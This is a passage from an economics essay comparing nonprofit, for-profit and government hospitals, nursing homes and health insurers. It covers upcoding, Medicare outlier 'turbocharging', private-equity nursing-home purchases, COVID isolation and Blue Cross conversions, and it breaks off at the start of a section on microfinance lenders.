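These results rule out the idea that nonprofit hospitals are indifferent to money. They are less damaging to Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, in which a nonprofit's founder still values profit, but at less than a dollar per dollar. When a few admissions are worth $3 million, a manager who values each dollar at 50 cents will make the same choice as one who values it in full. The state also wanted hospitals to admit Medicaid patients. A hospital that did so for the money was not cutting quality in ways that are hard to observe, which is the behaviour the theory is mainly about, so the programme didn't test it. The fall in uninsured patients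 is harder for defenders of nonprofits to explain.

According to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Hospital Financial Assistance Landscape Report*, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in the county both spend 1.5% of their revenue on help for patients who cannot pay their bills, while government hospitals spend 2.7%.

For-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals appear to choose different services. Some treatments earn more than they cost, such as surgery for many heart-attack patients under Medicare's prices, while others lose money for any hospital that offers them. A 2005 study by Jill Horwitz, cited in *Turbocharging Profits?* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2024), found that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, with nonprofits in between.

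A hospital that cared only about profit would have no reason to favour services that lose money, so Horwitz's finding suggests that nonprofits want something else as well. The finding doesn't show that this is because they are barred from distributing profits. Nonprofit hospitals must provide some charity care or community services in return for their tax exemption, and a for-profit hospital that got the same exemption on the same terms might keep the same services open.

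The finding is also consistent with Duggan's. A nonprofit hospital may keep a loss-making service open for its town and still prefer patients whose care will be paid for. Which services to offer is a long-term choice that donors, doctors and local politicians can see, but few outsiders know how many uninsured patients a hospital admits each year.

### Billing

Medicare has difficulty checking the diagnoses that hospitals report, so as a buyer it is in much the same position as the donor to the relief organisation. Some of the clearest differences researchers have found between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals are in how they report diagnoses.

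Upcoding means recording a patient's illness as a more expensive one. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied patients with pneumonia and respiratory infections. Doctors often struggle to tell these apart, but Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit, 23 points at hospitals that remained for-profit, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit status. After 1996, bad publicity and lawsuits reduced upcoding sharply.

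Hospitals that converted may have had more room to upcode because they had previously billed honestly. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, found evidence for this in hospitals' records from 1985 to 1996. A change in Medicare's rules in 1988 let a hospital raise its operating margin by five percentage points or more just by upcoding. The more a hospital could still increase its upcoding, the more likely it was to replace its management with a for-profit team. So part of the 37-point rise may reflect which hospitals converted. Even so, it was often the new managers who decided to upcode at these hospitals.

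Picone and colleagues found no increase in Medicare's payments per stay after conversions. This seems to conflict with a large rise in upcoding, but their estimate is too imprecise to show whether it does. For three or more years after a conversion, the estimate is compatible with anything from an 18% fall in payments to a 50% rise.

Upcoding also complicates the comparison of death rates. Researchers usually adjust for how ill the patients were, often using the diagnoses the hospital recorded. If two hospitals treat equally sick patients and 10% die at each, the hospital that records its patients as sicker will appear to have a lower death rate after adjustment. Picone and colleagues saw recorded severity rise after hospitals became for-profit, and suspected that upcoding was partly responsible. If so, their adjustment made the increase in deaths look smaller than it was.

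Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined a more lucrative scheme. Medicare makes an additional "outlier payment" for unusually expensive patients. Suppose the normal price for an operation is $10,000 and the hospital must bear the next $20,000 of costs itself. If it reports a cost of $100,000, Medicare also pays 80% of the remaining $70,000, or $56,000.

Medicare estimated a hospital's costs from its list prices, using the ratio of costs to prices from three or four years earlier. A hospital that doubled its list prices therefore appeared to have doubled its costs until the ratio reflected the new prices. The practice became known as turbocharging. Gupta and colleagues identified 180 hospitals that had probably done this between 1998 and 2003, when Medicare closed the loophole, and estimated that they received over $3 billion in excess payments.

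For-profits made up about 15% of hospitals but nearly 40% of the tenth whose list prices rose fastest. Almost no government hospitals took part. Nonprofits were not especially likely or unlikely to be in the top tenth, but the most extreme case that Gupta and colleagues found was a nonprofit hospital in New Jersey. In 1997, about 5% of its patients appeared expensive enough for an outlier payment. That share rose to 22% by 2003 and was under 7% the year after the loophole closed.

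### What hospitals did with the money

A hospital that overcharges the government might still spend the money on its patients. Studies by Duggan and by Gupta and colleagues traced where the money went and found different results.

Duggan found that California's nonprofit hospitals saved most of the money they received from the new programme. For every $100 they received, their net worth rose by $85, nearly all of it in financial assets. They didn't increase their spending on patient care, buildings or equipment. For-profit hospitals' net worth rose by $100 for every $100 received, but Duggan could not statistically distinguish the two figures. He concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit ones.

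The finding about nonprofits is solid, since Duggan's estimates make it unlikely that they put more than about $38 of each $100 they received into higher running costs. The comparison with for-profits is much weaker because few for-profit hospitals received large sums. In the programme's first year, for-profits received $21 million in total, compared with $66 million for nonprofits and $1.6 billion for public hospitals. The estimates are consistent with a considerable difference between nonprofits and for-profits in either direction.

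Duggan also checked whether the programme had helped newborns, the most common Medicaid patients. Infant mortality in California fell from 0.75% to 0.59% between 1990 and 1995, but it fell no faster in places where more Medicaid births had moved from public to private hospitals, or where local hospitals had received more money.

Gupta and colleagues compared 120 of the turbocharging hospitals with 1,396 others that had faced similar cuts in their normal Medicare payments. Over six years, the average turbocharging hospital gained $17 million in outlier payments. Its total gain was $67 million because other insurers also based their payments on its list prices.

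The nonprofits spent about three quarters of their additional revenue on running costs, mostly on things other than wages. At the for-profits, about $78 million per hospital left the hospital's books, presumably for the parent company. This was more than their additional revenue, which was possible because they also cut costs and ran down their net worth. The 30-day death rate among emergency patients fell by 0.4 percentage points at the nonprofits, about 3% of the previous rate, and did not change at the for-profits. Readmissions at the nonprofits rose by 0.6 percentage points, perhaps partly because patients who survive can be readmitted.

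These results favour the view that ownership matters, but the for-profit evidence comes largely from one chain, Tenet, which owned three quarters of the turbocharging for-profit hospitals. Tenet's five best-paid executives received $92.5 million in 2001, including gains on stock options, and its shareholders received $923 million between 2000 and 2004. Tenet later paid $788 million to settle the government's claims over outlier payments. Another for-profit chain might have used the money differently.

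The law also guarantees part of the difference, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to pay and must either spend its money or keep it. Tenet's payments to shareholders, which no nonprofit could match, are therefore not evidence about anyone's motives. The fall in deaths is better evidence that patients gained from the nonprofit form, but it is small, and Gupta and colleagues found no significant fall across all the turbocharging hospitals together.

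It is unclear why nonprofits saved the money in one case and spent it in the other. Gupta and colleagues suggest that managers see money from a loophole as temporary and not quite legitimate, so they quickly spend it on what Medicare intended it for. California's programme, by contrast, was official policy that hospitals could expect to continue. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the effect of ownership on spending depends on where the money came from, and neither study's findings can be generalised to all nonprofit hospitals.

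### For-profit rivals

Nonprofit hospitals behave differently depending on their competitors. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that nonprofits in markets with many for-profits were almost as likely to upcode as the for-profits.

One explanation is financial. Many hospitals have used their profits on well-insured patients to pay for treating the poor. If a for-profit rival attracts the well-insured patients, the nonprofit has less money for everyone else and may start to bill more aggressively to stay open. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan (2000) tested this explanation using California's subsidy programme and found that differences in nonprofits' finances didn't account for their different responses to the programme. He thinks the likely cause is stronger competition in areas with at least one for-profit hospital. The make-up of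 nonprofits' boards also varied between markets in a way that fits this account, which suggests that competition affected who governed the hospitals as well as how they billed.

For-profit chains may also choose to operate in places where hospitals already bill aggressively and regulators pay little attention. Silverman and Skinner found large regional differences in upcoding, so neighbouring hospitals may be similar partly because they share a region.

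If for-profits change their rivals' behaviour, comparisons within a market are harder to interpret. Suppose a nonprofit that is the only hospital in its town upcodes 10% of its pneumonia patients. In the next town, a nonprofit competes with a for-profit and both upcode 30%. A researcher who compares the two hospitals in the second town will find no effect of ownership, even though the for-profit's arrival tripled upcoding at the nonprofit. McClellan and Staiger's comparison within markets has the same limitation. It controls well for differences between places, but it can't detect an effect that for-profits have on every hospital nearby.

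This offers little support for the nonprofit form. If a nonprofit hospital starts to behave like a for-profit as soon as one opens nearby, its charter protects patients and insurers only where competition is weak.

### Managers

Part of the reason may be that managers want to keep their jobs. A nonprofit faces no takeover, but Dafny and Dranove's results suggest that its managers can still lose their positions. A board can sell the hospital or bring in a for-profit company to run it, and boards were more likely to replace managers who had passed up revenue. A nonprofit manager who knows this has a reason to upcode even if he can't keep any of the proceeds.

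Executive pay seems to work differently at nonprofit hospitals. Tenet's executives grew rich during the turbocharging years, but Gupta and colleagues found no increase in pay for senior executives at the nonprofit hospitals that used the same loophole. That fits the idea that nonprofits have soft incentives, meaning their managers gain little personally from higher profits. These managers still exploited the loophole, perhaps because their hospitals had lost income when Congress cut Medicare's normal payments in 1997.

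For-profit owners also differ in how hard they press for profit. Whaley and colleagues (2024) studied a private-equity firm's historically large buyout of a national hospital chain. After the buyout, the chain's hospitals treated more patients, earned more revenue and had higher operating margins. Their full-time staff grew more slowly, with some sign that part-time workers filled the gap, and they were slower to adopt new technology. People expect these kinds of changes when a nonprofit becomes for-profit, but this chain already belonged to investors. Studies that put all for-profit hospitals into one group average over such differences.

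People who think ownership doesn't matter can fairly say that patients have little reason to expect a better chance of survival at either a nonprofit or a for-profit hospital in the same city, and that nonprofits readily pursue money when enough of it is on offer. Those who think it matters can say that for-profit hospitals have exploited Medicare's billing rules more aggressively and chosen a more profitable mix of services. So far, the evidence that ownership affects billing is considerably stronger than the evidence that it affects survival.

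## Nursing homes: the care families can see and the care they cannot

A daughter who visits her father in a nursing home every Sunday can taste his lunch and look round his room. She can't see how long he waited for help on Tuesday night, and if he has dementia he may be unable to tell her. If the contract-failure theory is right, for-profit and nonprofit homes should be about equally good at the care she can see, because they compete for her on it, but for-profit homes should be worse at the care she can't. Researchers can test this more directly in nursing homes than in hospitals, because they can measure both kinds of care in the same building.

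Reputation is also a weak check on the quality of care, because most people have only one experience of a nursing home and many stays end badly even when the care is good.

### Ten outcomes in Minnesota

Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, tested the prediction with 2006 data on 367 Minnesota homes, of which 99 were for-profit, 219 were nonprofit and 49 were run by local governments. Minnesota law required homes to charge residents with the same medical condition the same price, whoever paid and however good the care, with adjustments only for local costs. Homes therefore could not openly offer worse care at a lower price to families who accepted the trade-off, as they can in most markets, and a home that saved money on care kept the saving.

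The table lists the ten outcomes from the easiest for a family to judge to the hardest. Each figure is the estimated difference from a for-profit home, with its standard error in brackets, after adjusting for residents' health, the home's size, its nurses' hours, its county and several other things. The figures are in logarithms, so 0.02 means about 2% more and −0.154 means about 14% less. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

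| Outcome | Can families observe it? | Who reported it | Nonprofit homes | Local government homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Yes | Homes | 0.072 (0.056) | 0.123 (0.076) |
| Infections | Yes | Homes | −0.061 (0.062) | −0.168 (0.085) |
| More visible violations of regulations | Yes | Inspectors | −0.079 (0.106) | −0.054 (0.144) |
| Enjoyment of food | Partly | Residents | 0.013 (0.009) | 0.015 (0.012) |
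| Safety of residents and their belongings | Partly | Residents | 0.012 (0.007) | 0.008 (0.009) |
| Comfort of surroundings | Partly | Residents | 0.012 (0.005) | 0.010 (0.007) |
| Antipsychotic drugs without a diagnosis of psychosis | Partly | Homes | −0.108 (0.074) | −0.029 (0.102) |
| Less visible violations of regulations | Partly | Inspectors | −0.154 (0.075) | −0.102 (0.101) |
| Satisfaction with life in the home | No | Residents | 0.014 (0.006) | 0.008 (0.008) |
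| Relationships with staff and other residents | No | Residents | 0.020 (0.008) | 0.032 (0.011) |

The data show no clear difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes on the three most visible outcomes. Nonprofits had about 14% fewer of the less visible violations, and their residents reported more satisfaction and better relationships. For-profit homes more often broke rules on testing emergency generators, maintaining smoke detectors and stopping infections from spreading, which are lapses a family could miss even after years of visits.

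Ben-Ner and colleagues conclude that nonprofit homes' advantage lies mostly in the care that families can't easily observe. The evidence that nonprofit homes were somewhat better is reasonable, but the evidence that their advantage depends on what families can observe is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

Ben-Ner and colleagues used their own judgment to decide how visible each outcome was, and they acknowledge that no systematic method exists. They class antipsychotic drugs as partly observable because outside doctors usually prescribe them, but a visiting relative might struggle to tell a drug's effects from an illness's.

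The gaps also don't grow steadily as care becomes harder to see. In the residents' survey, nonprofits score 1.3% higher on food and 1.4% higher on satisfaction, though only the satisfaction difference is statistically significant. The contrast between the two kinds of violation depends on comparing homes within the same county. When Ben-Ner and colleagues drop that restriction, nonprofits have about 18% fewer of the visible violations and 16% fewer of the less visible ones, although the estimate for visible violations is less certain.

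The difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes may depend as much on who reported an outcome as on who could see it. Nonprofits have no clear advantage on any of the three outcomes that homes reported themselves, but they have one on four of the seven that inspectors or residents reported. The health department's inspector general later found that for-profit homes across the country left more falls out of their reports than nonprofits did. If the same was true in Minnesota, similar recorded rates of falls could hide a real difference.

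The table compares homes with the same nurses' hours, so it also leaves out any benefit from employing more nurses. Nonprofits averaged about 3.7 hours of nursing per resident per day and for-profits about 3.4. This difference doesn't fit the theory well, since Ben-Ner and colleagues count staffing among the things a weekend visitor can notice, and competition should have made it equal.

Selection also remains a concern, because residents of the two kinds of home may differ in ways that medical records miss. Ben-Ner and colleagues reply that such differences would probably affect the visible outcomes as well, and those are similar. This offers some reassurance about residents but doesn't address the selection of founders. About a third of the nonprofits had a religious affiliation, but the secular ones had almost the same advantage in satisfaction, so religious founders alone can't explain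 it.

### Complaints, sedatives and the nearest home

Most of the earlier research that Ben-Ner and colleagues review also favours nonprofits. Weisbrod and Schlesinger found in 1986 that nonprofit homes took less advantage of what their customers didn't know. In 2006, Stevenson found that complaints were twice as common at for-profit homes. Complaints are a poor measure of hidden care because somebody has to notice a problem before complaining, but they don't rely on the home's own reporting.

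The evidence on sedatives is less clear. Some experts suspect that homes use antipsychotic drugs to quieten demanding residents and free up staff. In Minnesota, 19% of residents at for-profit homes took these drugs without a diagnosis of psychosis, compared with 16% at nonprofits. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But after adjustment for other differences between the homes, the relative gap shrinks from about a sixth to about a tenth, which could be due to chance. Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that homes use the drugs to free up staff, since the two groups of residents may have needed different drugs.

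According to the same review, Amirkhanyan found in 2008 that quality declined at local government homes that became for-profit, but not at those that became nonprofit. As with hospitals, a change of owner alone doesn't seem to explain the decline, though local governments may have sold different kinds of homes to the two kinds of buyer.

In *Effect of nursing home ownership on the quality of post-acute care*, Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) studied patients across the United States who entered a nursing home between January 2004 and June 2005, typically to recover after a hospital stay. To account for patients choosing their homes, they used distance from nonprofit and for-profit homes as an instrumental variable. Patients in nonprofit homes went to hospital less often within 30 days than those in for-profit homes, and their mobility, pain and everyday functioning improved more.

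Healthcare Economist's *Effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013) quotes the researchers' warning that a simple comparison, without the instrument, would have led them to wrongly find no systematic relationship between ownership and quality. The most likely reason is that sicker patients tended to choose nonprofit homes, which made those homes' care look worse than it was. If so, many studies that found no difference between the two forms of ownership may have missed a real one.

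Hospital visits are hard to interpret, however. Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues (2014) applied the same method to long-stay residents and again found that residents of nonprofit homes went to hospital less often, but they also found signs that nonprofits used a different threshold for sending someone there. One home may treat a chest infection on site while another sends an equally ill resident to hospital. In that case, the lower rate is evidence that ownership changed a decision, but not that the residents were healthier.

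### Private-equity purchases

A private-equity firm buys companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually sells them within three to seven years. Its managers earn most of their pay as a share of the profits, typically 20%, so they have a strong reason to raise the companies' value quickly.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that private-equity ownership of American nursing homes increased patients' deaths by 11%. They excluded nonprofit homes because these may have aims other than profit. The study therefore compares owners who press hard for profit with other for-profit owners, and does not directly measure how nonprofits compare with either.

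The 2023 revision of their working paper covers about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The paper follows 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, about one in six of whom died in the home or within 90 days of leaving.

The death rate at the purchased homes rose by 0.3 percentage points relative to other homes over the same years, or about 2% of the average. But their new patients were healthier than before. Fewer had dementia, for example, and they needed less help with everyday tasks, so deaths should have fallen. Gupta, Howell and colleagues corrected for this with a version of the distance method, using how much closer each patient lived to a private-equity home than to another for-profit home. The estimated increase rose to about 2 points, which is the 11%. This implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve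 years. The uncorrected estimate would imply about 3,400, so most of the total depends on the correction.

Several checks support the larger figure. The increase disappears when the researchers treat each purchase as if it had happened earlier, so the homes were probably not already getting worse. It remains in the five largest deals, where the chains were already big and stayed about the same size, so joining a large chain can't explain it. Patients who lived nearer to private-equity homes were similar in age and health to those who lived further away. However, the figure is imprecise. A related estimate for the average patient is 2.3 points, with an error range of roughly 0.3 to 4.3. Private-equity firms also chose which homes to buy, and the effect might be different at the homes they passed over.

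After a purchase, nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who do most of the bedside work, provided about 0.08 fewer hours per patient per day, a fall of 2.8%. Registered nurses, who have more training, provided about 0.04 more hours, a rise of 10%. Medicare requires homes to have a registered nurse on duty for a minimum number of hours, so the new owners may have protected the staff that the regulator watches most closely. They may also have wanted more skilled care for their sickest patients. Gupta, Howell and colleagues found that deaths rose proportionally more among lower-risk patients, who may depend more on an assistant to help them use the toilet or stay clean.

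Using earlier research on staffing, Gupta, Howell and colleagues calculate that cuts of this size to bedside hours would raise the death rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the estimated 2-point increase must therefore have some other cause, unless the estimate is too high.

Using the same distance method, they found that the amount billed per stay, nearly all of it to Medicare, rose by 8%. The uncorrected comparison shows a small fall, as expected if patients were healthier. The purchased homes also extended the stays of some patients who would otherwise have left within a few weeks. Medicare pays the full daily rate for the first 20 days, so lengthening a short stay brings in more money.

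After purchases, nursing homes paid more in rent, interest and fees to their new owners. Interest payments more than tripled, but the homes' reported net income didn't change. The Carlyle Group, for example, bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to pay rent on them. HCR ManorCare entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

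Other studies of private equity are less damning. Gupta, Howell and colleagues cite work by Huang and Bowblis, who used a similar distance method on long-stay residents of five Ohio chains and found little evidence of worse quality, though they didn't study deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private-equity firms increased staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it elsewhere. Healthcare Brew's *As private equity firms buy up nursing homes* (2025) reports that an October 2020 national study from Weill Cornell found no significant effect on staffing, COVID-19 cases or deaths, although private-equity homes tended to have less protective equipment.

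The increase in deaths suggests that a stronger profit motive can damage care that patients and families struggle to judge, which is one step in the case for nonprofits. It does not show whether nonprofit status weakens that motive enough to prevent the damage.

### Infections or all deaths

In 2020, nursing homes had to decide how strictly to isolate residents. Isolation protected residents from COVID-19 but separated them from their families, which could be dangerous for people with dementia.

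Melo (2023), in *Understanding Nonprofit and Government Ownership*, argues that ownership affected how strictly nursing homes isolated residents by changing how readily managers sided with staff. Nurses and care workers had reason to favour strict rules, which lowered their risk of infection while still letting them go home to their families each night. But a home that shut out relatives could lose customers. In Melo's version of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a manager who can't keep the profits gives up less by siding with the staff, so nonprofit and government homes isolate residents more. This resembles Glaeser's warning that nonprofits tend to follow the wishes of their senior employees.

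Phone-location data support the prediction. Compared with 2019, visitor numbers fell by 4.1 percentage points more at nonprofit and government homes than at for-profits. The next table shows the difference in cases and deaths per 100 residents, with a minus sign where for-profit homes had fewer. Melo adjusted the figures for local conditions, quality ratings, staff shortages and the share of residents with dementia.

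| Period | COVID-19 cases | COVID-19 deaths | Other deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2020 | 2.38 | 0.33 | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| September to December 2020 | 2.89 | 0.22 | −0.51 | −0.38 |
| December 2020 to April 2021 | 2.04 | −0.07 | −0.98 | −1.11 |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 4.87 | 0.10 | −3.55 | −3.49 |

Which type of nursing home looked better in the autumn of 2020 depends on the outcome measured. Nonprofit and government homes did better on infections and COVID-19 deaths, while for-profit homes did better on deaths from all causes. In the first period, the differences in deaths from other causes and from all causes could easily be due to chance.

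Melo thinks isolation caused the other deaths by speeding up residents' mental and physical decline. His earlier paper, *Intended and Unintended Effects of Nursing Home Isolation Measures* (Melo, 2022), links stricter isolation to more deaths from other causes, especially in the pandemic's second year. Consistent with his explanation, the gap in other deaths appeared after a delay and was larger at homes where more residents had dementia.

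The data on deaths begin in May 2020, so they can't show whether nonprofit homes already had higher death rates before the pandemic. They may well have, since the distance studies suggest that these homes attracted frailer residents. The gap also grew partly because the last period is four times as long as the second. The total gap in other deaths rose sevenfold between those periods, but the weekly gap rose by only about three quarters.

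The size of the effect is also surprising. If other deaths at for-profit homes had continued at their summer 2020 rate, about 19 in every 100 residents would have died in the last period. An additional 3.55 deaths per 100 is nearly a fifth of that, which is a lot to attribute to isolation rules when the difference in visitors was only about 4 percentage points.

Melo also puts nonprofit and government homes in one group, so that group's results can't show the effect of nonprofit ownership alone. In the unadjusted figures for the summer of 2020, nonprofits had the most deaths from all causes, at 9.5 per 100 residents, followed by for-profits at 8.3 and government homes at 6.9.

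*Understanding Nonprofit and Government Ownership*, the Mercatus Center's summary of research it published, claims that for-profit homes' rules were closer to what consumers wanted. The study does not measure this directly, and Melo's model does not require it to be true, since the model assumes only that staff wanted more isolation than was profitable.

In *Ownership, Asymmetric Information, and Quality of Care for the Elderly*, Alexeev, Dedyukhin and Polishchuk (2024) studied infections and reached a conclusion more favourable to the contract-failure theory. For-profit homes had significantly higher infection rates at first, but the gap steadily narrowed until the two forms were statistically equal. They attribute this to transparency, because during the pandemic the public could see infection and death figures for each home, which revealed previously hidden quality and gave for-profit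 homes a commercial reason to catch up.

Melo's figures only partly match the convergence that Alexeev and colleagues found. The weekly gap in cases more than halved between the autumn of 2020 and the last period, but it didn't disappear. Vaccines and experience, which arrived while the public was learning about each home's record, could also have narrowed the gap. So although the theory predicts convergence, the result from Alexeev and colleagues doesn't establish that visibility caused it.

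Other research on the pandemic is divided. American University's *Nursing Home Management and Public Health Crises* describes a study by Amirkhanyan in which residents of public and nonprofit homes were significantly less likely to catch COVID-19 or die of it in the first year. Nistotskaya and Dahlstrom (2024) reviewed the literature and found no systematic link between ownership and COVID-19 outcomes.

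A count of all deaths includes harm from the precautions as well as from the virus, and homes have less room to dispute it than a cause of death. But it also includes people who would have died under any rules, so it depends heavily on how frail the residents already were. Infection counts show more directly how well a home kept the virus out, but they leave out harm from the precautions. Neither measure includes months of loneliness among the residents who survived.

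The isolation decision is also a poor test of whether nonprofits protect hidden quality, because families knew they were being kept out, even if they couldn't foresee what the separation would do to their relatives. If Melo is right about the deaths, his result is better evidence that nonprofit managers give in to their staff than that they neglect care families can't see.

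## Nonprofit health insurers and microfinance lenders that became for-profit

If a nonprofit insurer's premiums rise after it becomes for-profit, its founder's values can't explain the rise, because the founder is the same before and after. But the directors chose when to convert. If they did so just as their market was becoming more profitable, premiums would have risen anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the rise to the new legal form. Conversions also tend to come with a merger, new capital or a new regulator, any of which could change decisions by itself.

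### Why Blue Cross plans converted

American hospitals started the first Blue Cross plans around 1930, so that patients could pay a small monthly premium instead of a bill they couldn't afford. Blue Shield plans later did the same for doctors' fees. States gave these plans tax breaks and exemptions from some insurance rules, and in return the plans were supposed to cover people whom no other insurer would take at a reasonable price (Lieber 2017, *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*).

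According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, the Blue plans originally charged everyone in an area the same rate, whatever their health. Suppose half of a plan's customers cost $1,000 a year to treat and half cost $3,000. The plan breaks even if it charges everyone $2,000. If a rival offers the healthy half a policy for $1,500, they leave, and the plan loses $1,000 on each customer who stays. Commercial insurers competed in roughly this way, and the Blue plans increasingly sought out healthy customers too while they were still nonprofits.

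In 1994 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association began to let its member plans become for-profit companies, and by 2003 plans in 16 states had converted. A for-profit plan could raise capital by selling shares, and could more easily merge with plans in other states and serve employers with offices across the country. Executives could also have a financial reason to convert. Those at CareFirst, which owned the plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, would have received $120 million from a proposed conversion.

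The economic case for converting was not always strong. Beaulieu concluded that CareFirst was unlikely to save money by growing larger. Nonprofit plans can also affiliate with each other. *What the Failed Elevance-Louisiana Blue Deal Still Explains About Blues Consolidation* (Peterson, 2026) describes a wave of such affiliations since the $2.5 billion sale of Louisiana's plan to a for-profit insurer collapsed in 2024.

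### Who gets the charity's money

When a charity changes its function, a common-law doctrine called cy pres requires its assets to serve a purpose as close as possible to the original one. Several health plans argued that the doctrine didn't apply to them because they had never been charities. Most state laws also didn't explain how to value a plan, so the amount that went to charitable purposes depended heavily on how hard officials pushed.

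In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. State officials approved the move without asking for anything in return, then changed their minds. Blue Cross first offered $100 million. *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the state had asked for at least 40% of the plan's WellPoint shares and that Blue Cross was offering 22.5%. The state's commissioner of corporations, Gary Mendoza, had some leverage because WellPoint needed his approval for a $1.89 billion merger. In 1996 Blue Cross gave up all its assets, worth $3.2 billion.

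Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) explains how the state arrived at that figure. The state hired independent consultants to value the company and took payment in shares as well as cash. Shares protect a charity against a low valuation because the charity gains if the company turns out to be worth more. The money went to two new foundations that make grants for health care, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described a plan for one foundation to sell the shares gradually and pass 80% of the proceeds to the other.

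Colorado relied on bidding, which led the insurer Anthem to raise its offer from $100 million to $155 million. But Colorado's plan had already agreed that if it accepted a higher bid from someone else, it would pay Anthem $6 million plus half the difference between the bids. WellPoint, which had offered $266 million, withdrew when the plan wouldn't say whether those terms applied. Nevada's regulators didn't value their state's plan before letting the Colorado plan take it over, and Nevada ended up with a $1.5 million foundation. OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation again raised the question of what a nonprofit should receive when it gives up its claim on a business.

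Even if the buyer pays full price, the public may be worse off than before. A buyer who expects to raise premiums can pay more for the plan, so policyholders may end up funding part of the foundation's endowment. And a foundation that has sold its shares has no say in whom the insurer covers.

### Premiums

*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny, 2019) tested whether converted plans raised premiums. Dafny studied conversions in 28 local markets across 11 states, using data on employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009. She left out California because its plan converted too early.

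Dafny compared these markets with ones where a Blue plan had tried to convert and failed. This deals with part of the selection problem, since the plans in both groups wanted to convert. Lieber adds that many of the bids failed because of disputes over assets and executives' bonuses, which probably had little to do with where premiums were heading. According to a 2012 draft of Dafny's study, quoted by The Incidental Economist, premiums had followed similar trends in the two groups before the conversions.

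On average, conversions had no clear effect on premiums. But the 2012 draft found that premiums rose by about 13% where the converting plan had held more than about 20% of the market, and hardly changed where it had held less. An appendix by Dafny repeats the analysis with markets from 47 states and finds a rise of about 10% where the plan's share was large and no clear change where it was small. These figures are for policies under which the insurer pays the claims. The effect was smaller and less certain where employers paid the claims and hired the insurer only to run the plan.

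In the 47-state comparison, where the converting plan was large, premiums rose by about 15% at the plan itself and 10% at its competitors. When the biggest seller in a market raises its price, the others can follow without losing many customers, so the large nonprofit may have been holding down everyone's premiums. Among hospitals, for-profits seemed to influence nonprofits instead, as nonprofits billed more aggressively where they faced for-profit rivals.

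Higher premiums could also have paid for better insurance. Dafny used employees' choices of plan to estimate quality, after accounting for price and other features, and found no sign of improvement. That is reasonable evidence that service didn't improve in ways employees notice, but it can't show whether insurers changed how they treat rare and expensive claims.

Another possibility is that rivals had higher costs. After conversions, the share of premiums that rivals spent on medical care rose by about 3 percentage points, while the converted plans' share barely changed. Dafny, quoted in PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, takes this as a sign that for-profit plans are more likely to avoid sick customers, who then go elsewhere. Sicker customers could explain some of the rise in rivals' premiums, but not the rise at the converted plans.

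The 11 states also represent fewer than 11 separate decisions to convert. In eight of them, the Blue plan belonged to Anthem, a mutual that became a shareholder company under a single plan it filed in 2001. This reduces one concern about selection, because Anthem is unlikely to have timed one conversion to suit eight different states. But the results may partly reflect how one company's managers behaved. Dafny's finding holds when any single state is removed, but that is a weaker test than removing all eight Anthem states.

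The appendix also reports results by type of conversion. Premiums rose by about 6% after mutuals became for-profit, a result on the border of statistical significance. They didn't clearly change after nonprofits became mutuals. They fell by an estimated 8% after nonprofits became for-profit directly, though this could easily be chance. The evidence that shareholder-owned insurers use their market power therefore comes mainly from mutuals that became for-profit. That makes sense, since a mutual that overcharges its customers is overcharging its owners. But this evidence only weakly supports the idea that the non-distribution constraint keeps premiums down.

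### Coverage

Dafny found no significant change in the share of people without insurance, which opponents of the conversions had feared would rise. More people enrolled in Medicaid where the converting plan had been large, which suggests that some families gave up private insurance when it became more expensive.

Lieber compared all 16 states that had conversions with the rest and found that coverage rose after conversion. Five years on, working-age people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have insurance than he would otherwise expect, which amounts to about a million people. States where conversions failed had no similar increase. His result may differ from those of earlier researchers because he included five states that Dafny's study left out and allowed more time for the effect to build up.

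The gains went only to healthy people without disabilities, and only in markets where the law let insurers charge sick people more. Lieber concludes that the Blue plans had probably covered riskier people before they converted. Conversion seems to have helped if a plan's mission was to insure as many people as possible. But the states' original bargain was about insuring people nobody else would take, and conversion probably did some harm to that mission.

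### Lenders that became banks

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people who can't borrow from ordinary banks. Most began as charities and relied on donations. In most countries, a lender that is a charity can't take savings deposits, partly because it has no owners whom regulators or depositors could hold responsible if it failed. A lender that becomes a shareholder-owned company gains access to deposits, commercial loans and investors' money.

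D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2017), in *From NGOs to Banks*, studied 66 microfinance lenders that became for-profit. They used each lender's years as a charity, its size, its age and national income to predict what would have happened without the conversion, then compared this prediction with what happened over the next seven years. The table gives averages from the 2016 working paper.

| | Before | After | Change attributed to conversion |
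|---|---|---|---|
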